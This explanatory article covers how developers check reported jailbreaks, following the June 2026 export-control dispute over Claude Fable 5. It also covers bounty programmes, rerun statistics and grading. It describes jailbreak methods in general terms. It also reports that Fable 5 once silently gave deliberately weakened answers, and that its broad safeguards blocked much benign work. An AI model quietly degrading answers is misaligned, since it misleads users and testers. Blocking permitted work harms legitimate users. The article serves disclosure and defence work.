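# How AI developers verify a reported jailbreak, and what evidence a restriction needs

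## What is a jailbreak, and what happened to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, the measures its developer uses to limit misuse. Many official statements call it a "bypass". Researchers find jailbreaks in every model on the market, and many do little harm. When someone reports one, the developer has to check whether the technique works and what an attacker would gain from it, and then decide whether to patch the safeguards, limit access to the model or withdraw it.

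In June 2026, the US Commerce Department put export controls on two models from the AI company Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and its sister model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 three days earlier, and researchers at Amazon had reported a jailbreak of it. Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak was serious, but took both models offline for everyone. The controls lasted eighteen days.

### How a developer protects a model

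A model that writes good software can usually also find vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker into a system. It may also be able to write exploits, which are programs that use those flaws. Specialists call these abilities dual use because defenders need much of the same skill to find flaws and repair them. Removing the abilities would make the model much less useful to honest programmers, so developers keep them and add safeguards, usually several at once.

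The developer first trains the model to decline dangerous requests, such as one for help with extortion software. This relies entirely on the model recognizing that a request is dangerous, which it can fail to do when the request comes in an unfamiliar form.

A classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that provides a second check by reading requests and outputs during the conversation and blocking those it classifies as dangerous. It works from written rules about what to block and what to allow, which Anthropic calls a constitution. Anthropic later rewrote the constitution for biology to specify in detail which harmless uses to allow. Fable 5 came with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

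When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, normally answers instead, and the user gets a notice of the switch, according to Anthropic's launch post of 9 June. An honest user blocked by mistake still gets a useful answer, while an attacker gets only what the weaker model can give. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch.

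Developers can also limit who uses a model and monitor how people use it. Much of this monitoring happens after the fact. In 2025, Anthropic was already pairing classifiers that block in real time with more powerful ones that search for jailbreaks offline. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it also required all traffic, including business customers' traffic, to be kept for 30 days so that its staff could study new jailbreaks and spot attacks spread over many requests. It promised not to train new models on the data.

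Anthropic calls the combination "defense in depth". No single layer has to be perfect, as long as an attacker who gets through one is likely to meet another. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the shutdown, describes the aim as making jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and using monitoring to catch the ones that succeed.

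### The safety margin

Classifiers let some harmful requests through and block some harmless ones. A developer who moves the threshold for blocking gets fewer mistakes of one kind and more of the other. Suppose a library runs a reading assistant that must not give away how novels end. A classifier that blocked only plain requests for the ending would miss disguised ones, so the library blocks every question about the last chapter, although most readers who ask only want to know how long it is. The safety margin is the set of probably harmless questions that the library blocks on purpose.

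In July 2026 Anthropic published the categories by which Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers are meant to sort requests:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests; writing exploits | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Testing encryption protocols for research; finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
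| Benign use | Debugging; security training; fixing simple or already identified flaws | Allow; a block is probably a false positive |

A researcher who asks Fable 5 to help test an encryption protocol may therefore be blocked, though Anthropic does not consider such work very worrying. The company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and many users complained that the safeguards were too broad. Anthropic chose a wide margin so that it could release the model sooner, while it was still learning to distinguish good requests from bad ones more finely. It has since adjusted the margin, and Fable 5.1 is allowed to help with some vulnerability searches that were blocked in Fable 5.

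The safety margin also means that a jailbreak can get past the classifier without reaching what it protects. Suppose a reader finds an odd phrasing that gets the library's assistant to talk about the length of the last chapter. The reader has got past the classifier, but the ending is still secret. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic calls a jailbreak that only intrudes into the safety margin "minor", and it put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in that class.

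### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour. In the library example, it would be a phrasing that gets the assistant to reveal the ending of one detective story but fails on every other book. Such a jailbreak can still be harmful if that behaviour is, but Anthropic rates most narrow harmful jailbreaks as low to moderate in severity because an attacker usually needs more than one kind of help.

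A universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviours with one technique. Developers fear this kind most because a real cyberattack has several stages, such as finding a way in and then moving from machine to machine, and a universal jailbreak could help with all of them.

The difference between a "narrow" and a "universal" jailbreak is one of degree. In 2025, Anthropic set something like a threshold when it described the most worrying techniques as those that extract detailed and accurate information for the majority of questions within a domain. The 2026 wording, "a wide range of harmful behaviors", is looser. People who disagree about whether a finding is universal may be drawing the line in different places.

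Before the release of Fable 5, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, a programme that pays for reported flaws, without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress towards one in brief initial testing. Anthropic wrote at launch that it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks completely, and that it hoped to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale.

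People sometimes call it a jailbreak when a user gets Claude to reveal its system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation starts. Anthropic does not count this as a cybersecurity risk and publishes those instructions itself.

### One model, two products

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model but have different safeguards and users. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with the full set of classifiers. It lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for Mythos 5 and gave that version to members of Project Glasswing, a programme that provides Anthropic's strongest models to companies that defend important software. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described the recipients as a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

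Glasswing had started in April with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. That model could find previously unknown vulnerabilities, even in code that human experts had examined for decades, and combine them into a working attack without human help. Anthropic judged it too dangerous for general release until better safeguards existed. Fable 5 resulted from the work on those safeguards, which alone kept its users from accessing the hacking skills of Mythos 5. A jailbreak of Fable 5 does not necessarily expose those skills, because it may unlock only part of what the classifiers block. The two sides disagreed about how much the Amazon technique had unlocked.

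### From the release to the return

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. The company had told the government several times that the release was coming and had heard no objection, according to a source close to Anthropic cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner and one of Anthropic's largest investors, then tested Fable 5. They found a way to prompt it to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic, but they don't say when. It is also unclear why Amazon ran the tests. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, according to Nolan (2026) in *How a warning from Amazon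 led the White House to shut down*. Amazon has declined to discuss the matter.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was on a call with White House officials that had been scheduled for another purpose. Jassy mentioned the finding, according to two sources whom Herrera and Nolan describe as familiar with Amazon, and the officials suggested taking it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and added a broader concern about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models. According to Axios, Amazon called officials that night to share the report itself, and at least five other companies called between Thursday evening and Friday morning. A Reuters source cited in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026) also said Jassy was among several technology leaders who raised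 concerns that week.

Accounts of Friday 12 June from the administration and Anthropic differ. An administration official told Axios that officials had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that on a call at 1 pm Eastern time, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further detail. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could produce the same results. The models were still running when the deadline passed at 2:30 pm.

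Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an is-informed letter, which the department uses to tell one company privately that it now needs an export licence. Anthropic now needed a licence before it could give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, anywhere in the world. This applied to its own foreign employees and to foreign nationals inside the United States, because US law treats giving them controlled technology there as a "deemed export". Lutnick wrote of a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to the Reuters account in Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic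 complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

Anthropic had to block everybody in order to block foreign nationals, although the order did not require it to cut off American users. The order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. By about 10 pm both models were offline for all customers, while Anthropic's other models stayed available. According to Nolan, the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

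Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks had ended with the controls still in place. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who had been shown the Amazon report by Anthropic before the order, called for an end to the controls. On Thursday 18 June Politico reported that Anthropic and the government were working on a deal to restore access and develop a joint way of judging future jailbreaks. Anthropic also trained an additional classifier against the reported technique, and government researchers tested the classifier.

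Mythos 5 came back first. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter of Friday 26 June in which Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Anthropic's own foreign employees and for a list of named organisations and their foreign employees. The list held more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed restricted for four more days.

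On Tuesday 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models but kept the right to reimpose them. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports from the letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on Wednesday 1 July, after more than eighteen days offline. At that point, Mythos 5 was running again at the approved US organisations, and Anthropic was still working with the government on access for the other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones.

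### Four questions in one dispute

The quarrel over Fable 5 mixed together four questions that need different evidence.

Someone can check whether the technique worked by repeating it, and the sides mostly agreed on this point. Anthropic had seen a demonstration and accepted that the model had identified vulnerabilities.

It is harder to establish whether the jailbreak mattered. That depends on what an attacker could do with the output that they could not already do with other available tools. Anthropic said attackers gained nothing important, while officials maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous capabilities.

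If the finding did matter, what response was proportionate? The options ranged from adding a classifier, which would also block honest programmers more often, to withdrawing a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A finding can be real and worth fixing without justifying a shutdown, though a short shutdown can be reasonable while the facts are still uncertain.

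The government and Anthropic disagreed about who had to prove what. According to David Sacks, a White House adviser, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls when the company refused. That left Anthropic to show that the model was safe enough to remain available. Anthropic wanted the government to show the danger first, and objected that it had received only verbal evidence of a potential narrow jailbreak. Neither side could point to an accepted rule. When the controls ended, Anthropic wrote that developers had no agreed standard for deciding which jailbreaks were most urgent, and that governments had none for deciding when to act.

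## How does a jailbreak report reach the developer, and who grades it?

Amazon could take its finding straight to Anthropic and to senior officials. A researcher without such contacts has to use an email address, a web form or a bug bounty. The channel affects how much evidence the developer gets and who else hears about the problem. In nearly all channels, the developer that receives the report also grades it.

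### What a checkable report contains

A developer checks a report by trying to get the same result. Anthropic's general bug bounty policy of May 2026 therefore denies a reward to anyone whose report is too thin to reproduce. It also asks people who write in about jailbreaks for enough detail to replicate them, without spelling out what that detail is. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and consulted 49 experts, including staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Most of the items below come from their comparison:

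- The full prompts and outputs, in order, with everything that came earlier in the conversation. A classifier may block one wording and allow another, so a paraphrase is of little use to the developer.
- The exact model, its version and settings, and the product it ran in. People use Claude on Anthropic's website, through its programming interface and inside other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. Most of the 12 systems ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box.
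- The date and time. Developers change safeguards while a model's name stays the same, so a technique that fails today may have worked when the researcher tried it.
- The number of attempts, including the failures. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time. One success in two attempts is usually more worrying than one in five hundred, although an attacker who can automate the attempts may not mind the difference.
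- Whether the researcher has published the technique or soon will. People who handle reports said they need this to decide what to fix first. Only two of the forms ask for it: Google's, and that of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a body at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates fixes for software flaws.

Developers want all of this, but long forms discourage people from reporting. The form run by MITRE, an American research organisation, has 53 fields, while OpenAI's form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd has seven. The most harmful outputs are also hard to send safely. A researcher may reasonably black out parts of an answer about chemical weapons, so the developer has to reproduce the answer to see how harmful it was.

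A screenshot can't settle whether a reported jailbreak is real, because it shows one answer without the failed attempts and often without the conversation that led up to it. In June, a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards on cyber and chemistry topics, and screenshots of the results circulated. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic replied that the posts did not prove a real jailbreak. A screenshot of Fable 5 can also crop out the notice that the weaker Opus 4.8 has taken over, so the viewer may not know which model wrote the answer.

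The viewer also can't tell whether dangerous-looking text is accurate. In March 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek responded to a report in which its model seemed to have revealed its system prompt and "internal parameters". DeepSeek accepted that the reporter had found an ordinary jailbreak, but concluded that the model had made up the prompt and parameters. Its reply appears in the CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025).

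A spoken description gives the developer even less, since there is no prompt to rerun. Two people can talk about "the jailbreak" without knowing whether they mean the same technique. In June, Anthropic complained that the government had given it only a spoken description.

### Anthropic's two programmes

Anthropic runs separate programmes for biology and cybersecurity, with very different terms. The biology column below follows Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* as it stood in May 2026. Most of the cybersecurity column comes from *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), an essay by two researchers who look for jailbreaks professionally.

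| | Biology bounty | Cyber jailbreak programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who can submit | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts | Anyone |
| What Anthropic wants | New universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats | Possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 |
| Payment | Up to $35,000 | None |
| Who grades | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Going public | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Allowed once the researcher has coordinated the timing with Anthropic |
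| Telling other developers | Unclear | Allowed |

Accepted participants in the biology bounty get free access to a model with the same classifiers as Anthropic's most advanced public model. They also get a set of harmful biology questions that their technique has to make the model answer. Every participant gets the same set, so Anthropic can more easily measure how "universal" a technique is by counting how many of the questions it gets the model to answer. Anthropic grades the answers for detail and accuracy using an internal rubric, pays on a sliding scale based on those grades, and has the final say. A researcher who got only one dangerous answer out of the model would probably earn nothing.

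An earlier public challenge used the same idea. In February 2025, Anthropic set eight levels, each with a question related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and offered $20,000 to the first person to pass them all with a single jailbreak. The prize for using a different jailbreak at each level was $10,000. HackerOne, the bounty platform that ran the challenge with Anthropic, counted 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Four teams passed every level and shared $55,000. One had a universal jailbreak and two used several separate ones. HackerOne called the fourth team's technique "borderline-universal", so grading still required some judgement even with a fixed set of questions.

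Anthropic first offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased safety system, and raised the maximum to $25,000 in May 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). That month it also began accepting reports of universal biology jailbreaks that people had found on social media and other public forums.

Cyber jailbreaks had no comparable public channel when Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5. Anthropic's general bug bounty covers flaws in the company's own code and infrastructure and excludes jailbreaks. Its policy gives an email address for reporting them instead. Anthropic opened the cyber programme on HackerOne when Fable 5 returned in July, and the same announcement included its draft CJS scale for grading cyber jailbreaks, so researchers can at least see the kind of rubric the company has in mind.

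### OpenAI, Google and the others

OpenAI also runs bounties for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote terms that extend it to "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for its model GPT-5.5, commenters on the forum Hacker News objected that if OpenAI rejected a submission, the participant would have no recourse and would still have to keep quiet.

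Google excludes jailbreaks from its bounty programme and relies on the feedback buttons in its products instead. It argues that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". This argument has some merit, since a bounty works best when a report leads to a specific fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

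They also tried Google's feedback buttons. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement. A separate form for legal complaints comes with a warning that Google may take no action. Neither has a place to describe the jailbreak technique, so Google would receive the bad answer but not the method that produced it.

Other companies exclude jailbreaks for similar reasons. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined AI vendors' disclosure policies and found seven that ruled out some "attacks" because the model was behaving as expected. Amazon explained that such reports may concern only responsible use of AI, with "no clear application security impact" for the company to verify. A jailbroken model is still answering prompts as it normally does, unlike software with a flaw, which breaks a rule that engineers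 wrote down. A security team with no experience of judging harmful answers may not know how to handle such a report.

Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, also exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes. SpaceXAI refers people to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with screenshots and redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

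### Developers as their own graders

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object mainly that developers grade their own failures. A company that advertises how well its model withstood outside testing has a reason to call a successful jailbreak minor. Outsiders usually can't check the grade because the rubric is private, and a finding that one developer puts in its top severity class might barely interest another. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper write that even in this work, developers listen but dispute the severity of findings and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

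Anthropic may well have been right to class the Fable 5 jailbreaks as minor, but it was judging its own product while trying to get it back on the market.

They also suspect that developers stay quiet for fear of lawsuits, since a written record of a known danger could help someone prove negligence. But they don't describe a case in which a developer ignored a report for that reason, and a developer with too few people to read reports would also fail to respond.

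Their complaint about non-disclosure agreements is easier to check. Anthropic's biology terms do forbid participants from disclosing any jailbreak without consent, "even resolved ones", and make no exception for governments or other developers. A participant who discovers that the same technique works on a competitor's model may be unable to warn the competitor. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and had reviewed the Amazon report, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell a company what is wrong with it.

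Anthropic's policy invites anyone to email the company about jailbreaks, so the essay goes too far in saying that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to report a biology jailbreak directly to a developer. But the policy puts jailbreaks outside the bug bounty, and it is unclear whether its promises, such as a reply within three business days and no legal action against researchers acting in good faith, apply to someone who writes to that address.

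Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic's cyber programme is more open than its biology bounty because the June order pressured the company to show a credible process. The timing supports this explanation. Safety is another plausible reason, because defenders can repair a software flaw once they know about it, but nobody can take back instructions for making a pathogen once they are out.

### The case for secrecy before a fix

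An attacker may need no special skill to copy a jailbreak prompt, so if a researcher posts a working one before the developer has blocked it, people can use it at once to collect dangerous information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge this risk and would let agreements keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret. They object to secrecy that never ends or that shuts out people who could help.

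Software security has long used a compromise in which the researcher keeps quiet for a limited period, often a few months, while the company prepares a fix, and then publishes. The researcher can still warn other affected parties privately during that period. This compromise needs some adjustment for jailbreaks. The two that CERT/CC described in 2025 worked on several companies' models with almost the same wording, so publishing as soon as one developer had a fix would have exposed the others' users. That is a good reason to tell the other developers immediately and wait longer before telling the public.

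Secrecy also protects less when someone else could easily find the same jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Keeping one of those jailbreaks secret for a year would probably protect few people. A long period of secrecy makes more sense for a technique that took a specialist months to find.

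Strict terms can also drive researchers away, and some already publish on social media instead of signing them. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate channels that pay well, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. That risk is an argument for paying people who report cyber jailbreaks too.

### Outside graders and a shared form

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want some changes immediately. Developers would publish their rubrics in enough detail for an expert in biology or cybersecurity to tell whether a finding qualifies as severe. Ideally, a researcher who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval. It would also have to count the case in published statistics, so the public could see if it regularly graded too low. Agreements would allow researchers to warn governments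 and other affected developers, and to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period.

For the longer term, they propose a clearinghouse, an independent organisation that would receive jailbreak reports year-round and grade them on one scale. It would bring in outside specialists to check whether outputs that look dangerous actually are. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a time-limited embargo. Afterwards it would credit the researcher, pay a bounty from a fund the developers pay into, and publish how long each fix took. If the clearinghouse had existed in June, Anthropic and the White House could have worked from the same file and the same outside grade.

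The model for handling jailbreak reports is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has coordinated software fixes since 1988 and has already handled jailbreaks. In 2025 it received reports of two that worked across many chatbots. It notified most of the companies on 6 March, but Meta only on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published a notice describing the jailbreaks in general terms on 25 April. CERT/CC considered each jailbreak low in severity by itself, but more worrying because it worked on so many services. According to the notice, various companies had changed their services in response. Of the seven companies listed individually, only DeepSeek has a statement there.

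CERT/CC could warn the companies and publish a notice, but nothing in the notice shows that anyone retested the fixes. In December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relayed a security researcher's claim that a jailbreak called Inception still worked on Claude. One of the two jailbreaks from 2025 had the same name. The researcher reported using the same prompts as before, even though Anthropic had marked the report "resolved", and complained that the company did not answer emails. This is one person's account, but an outside body could quickly settle whether the jailbreak still works by running the prompts again.

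FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues built after their survey, deals with an earlier step. It is a free online form for reporting a flaw in any general-purpose AI system. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities and does not accept the material. Otherwise, it shows only the questions that fit the case. Six fields are required, and a reporter can fill in up to 30. The form produces a file in a standard format that different organisations' computers can read, and the reporter chooses who should get it.

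One report can in principle reach dozens of developers, agencies and databases this way. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledge in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that when the tool came out on 1 July 2026, it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It connects to CERT/CC, among others. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, specialists at CERT/CC review the reports and, if they think it is warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give a flaw an identification number from the catalogue that the software industry already uses.

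FLARE-AI does not test or grade jailbreaks, and a report that fills in only the six required fields may lack the detail needed to reproduce the jailbreak. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copies of reports, partly because a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. A clearinghouse that graded jailbreaks would find it harder to avoid keeping such a store, because its graders would need the working prompts.

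## How does a developer check that the reported technique works?

A developer with a usable report still has to check whether the technique does what the reporter thinks it does. The developer starts with the easiest check, confirming that the output came from the model in question. It then reruns the prompts, counts how often they succeed, works out which safeguard failed, and grades the answers for accuracy and harm. Finally, it searches its records for other people using the same technique. Honest testers can make mistakes at every step, and outsiders can't carry out some of the steps.

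### Which model wrote the output

An alarming answer attributed to Fable 5 may have come from Opus 4.8, which normally takes over when Fable 5's classifier triggers a block. If so, the classifier worked as intended, and the answer is evidence only about Opus 4.8.

In the Claude apps, an answer that follows a switch is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the conversation then stays on Opus until the user changes it back by hand. Someone who starts a chat with Fable 5 and triggers one switch will therefore keep getting answers from Opus, though the notice may by then be far up the page.

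Customers who reach Claude through its programming interface see something different. A blocked request there simply comes back refused, unless the customer has set up a switch to another model. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, each response includes the name of the model that produced it, and normally a marker where one model took over from another. Two situations can still confuse a tester:

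- A classifier can step in halfway through an answer that is arriving piece by piece. The weaker model then continues from the unfinished text, so a single answer contains the work of two models. The response opens with Fable 5's name even though Opus wrote the end.
- For about an hour after a switch, the system may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the weaker model. These answers have no takeover marker, because no model declined the request. The tester has to check the name of the answering model every time.

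In June, professional testers had to search logs to learn which model had done the work. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, recorded each switch between models in a separate log and not in the answer. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of them, and Opus took over partway through. These testers were measuring ability, but a jailbreak tester would face the same problem. Testing software such as Inspect, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), now records that a classifier declined a request and which policy area triggered the refusal.

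At launch, Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about developing AI models and did not tell the user, according to Fortune (2026). A tester who got a poor answer in this area couldn't tell whether the model lacked the ability or a safeguard had weakened the answer. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic, but researchers objected that it could distort their tests. WinBuzzer (2026), which describes the safeguard as a measure against distillation, reported that by 11 June the company had apologised and replaced the hidden weakening with a visible switch to Opus 4.8.

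The developer can check a reported technique better than anyone else because it can look up its own record of the request. It can do this only if the record still exists and it has the request's ID, or at least the account and the time.

### Rerunning the prompts

A fair rerun uses the same model version, settings and surrounding material as the reported attempt. Fable 5's classifiers check everything the model reads, including web search results, attached files and its memory of earlier chats. A classifier may therefore block a prompt in one account and allow it in another. A developer that copies only what the reporter typed could fail to reproduce a real jailbreak.

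The tester also has to start a new conversation for each attempt. If they repeat a blocked prompt in the same conversation, Opus may be the model answering for the next hour. Twenty such repeats would look like twenty attempts on Fable 5, although only the first reached its classifiers.

The state of the safeguards on the day of the report is often the hardest thing to reproduce. Anthropic changed the hidden safeguard within two days of the launch and updated its biology classifier on 6 August. In between, it trained the classifier against the Amazon technique, and it says the classifier now blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Someone who first tried the technique in July would probably have seen only blocked requests and could have wrongly concluded that Amazon's researchers had made a mistake.

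A developer can avoid this error by keeping old versions of its classifiers and testing against the one that was running at the time. Anthropic evidently kept the June version for a while, because government researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. The public can use only the current version, and couldn't use Fable 5 at all from the evening of 12 June until 1 July.

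The developer must also be sure it is rerunning the right technique. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic had seen a demonstration and read a report, but it could say only that it believed this report was the basis of the government's order. It spent much of the next two weeks going through the report and the evidence with Amazon and the government.

### How many attempts are enough

Because a model's answers vary, one failed rerun proves very little. How little depends on how often the technique works.

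Suppose a technique works 2% of the time and attempts are independent. A tester who makes 50 attempts has about a 36% chance (0.98^50) of seeing no success, and might then report that the technique doesn't work. The tester would need 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

The same calculation for other success rates gives:

| True success rate | Chance that 50 attempts all fail | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of one success |
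|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 2% | 36% | 149 |
| 1% | 61% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 78% | 598 |

A tester who sees no success in 50 attempts can be fairly confident only that the true success rate is below about 6%. A single success also leaves the rate uncertain, since one success in 149 attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 0.1% to nearly 4%.

Real attempts are often not independent. A classifier that blocks a certain wording once will probably block it again, so a developer may learn little more from sending 149 copies of one prompt than from sending it once. Attackers therefore vary the wording. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* mentions "Best-of-N jailbreaking", in which someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one will work. A developer that reruns only the reported wording may badly underestimate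 how well the technique works for an attacker who uses a script to vary the prompt.

Testers also mean different things by "an attempt". Before the launch, one of Anthropic's outside partners sent Fable 5 harmful cyber requests as single messages, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that had 400 turns to complete one short task and could restart or go back whenever a safeguard blocked it. Most of these tasks were simple, and the company had seen no successful jailbreak on more complex, realistic ones. An attacker who fails 399 times in such a session and then succeeds has a success rate of 0.25% per message and 100% per session, so a percentage in a jailbreak report means little unless the reader knows which rate it gives.

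### Which safeguard failed

When Fable 5 itself declines a request, the user can argue, rephrase or ask again, and sometimes the model then complies. Even then, the classifiers still check the next request and answer. In the library example, a reader might persuade the reluctant assistant to discuss the plot, but the filter on questions about the last chapter would still run.

According to a billing guide from Anthropic, the programming interface returns the same "refusal" status whether the model refuses a request or a classifier blocks it. A separate field shows which classifier blocked the request, but it is empty when a refusal doesn't fit a named category. A tester who records only the status can't tell whether the model or a classifier stopped the failed attempts, or which of them the successful attempt got past.

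If the classifier did not block an answer, the developer still has to decide whether it should have. Anthropic counts questions about historical vulnerabilities and security practices found in textbooks as benign, so answering them is not a failure, even if the answer sounds sinister. Fraud and scams that involve no malware fall outside the cybersecurity classifiers, although other classifiers may cover them. The classifier has failed only if the output belongs to a category it was supposed to block, and even then the output may lie within the safety margin.

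A classifier may interrupt an answer after the first lines have appeared. Anthropic tells programmers to discard such fragments, but someone eager to show off a jailbreak can take a screenshot of one, and viewers won't know that the answer was cut off.

The developer can answer most of these questions by looking up the classifier's decision on the original request and by testing the model and the classifier separately. Outsiders can only test the two together and have to guess from the result.

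### Grading the outputs

Someone then has to decide which outputs are accurate and harmful. People can't read every output from hundreds or thousands of attempts, so testers usually use another AI model to grade them. Even a fairly good grader can produce very misleading totals when real successes are rare.

Suppose a tester makes 10,000 attempts and 0.5% of them, or 50, succeed. The automatic grader correctly flags 90% of these, or 45, but also wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,950, or 199. Only 45 of the 244 flagged attempts, about 18%, are real successes. The tester would report a success rate of 2.4%, almost five times the true rate.

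If half of all attempts on a poorly defended model truly succeeded, about 98% of the same grader's flags would be correct. A grader that is reliable on poorly defended models can therefore be unreliable on a strongly protected one.

A second grader helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first grader's. In the example, a second grader with the same error rates would keep about 40 of the 45 real successes and only 4 of the 199 false ones, so about 91% of the remaining flags would be real, but the two graders together would miss almost a fifth of the true successes. In practice the gain is probably smaller, because AI models tend to misjudge some of the same answers.

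In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence ran automated attacks on Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. An AI grader flagged 6,840 apparent successes. Franco then gave all of them to five AI models, each from a different company, and counted a jailbreak as confirmed only if at least four judged the answer harmful. This process confirmed 3,217 of the jailbreaks, or 47%.

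The share that survived ranged from 15.5% in one series of attacks to 93.8% in another. Part of this gap may be due to the first grader, since the series with the highest share used a different one. But among the series with the same first grader, the share still ranged from 15.5% to 71.8%, so a developer can't correct a single grader's raw count by simply halving it.

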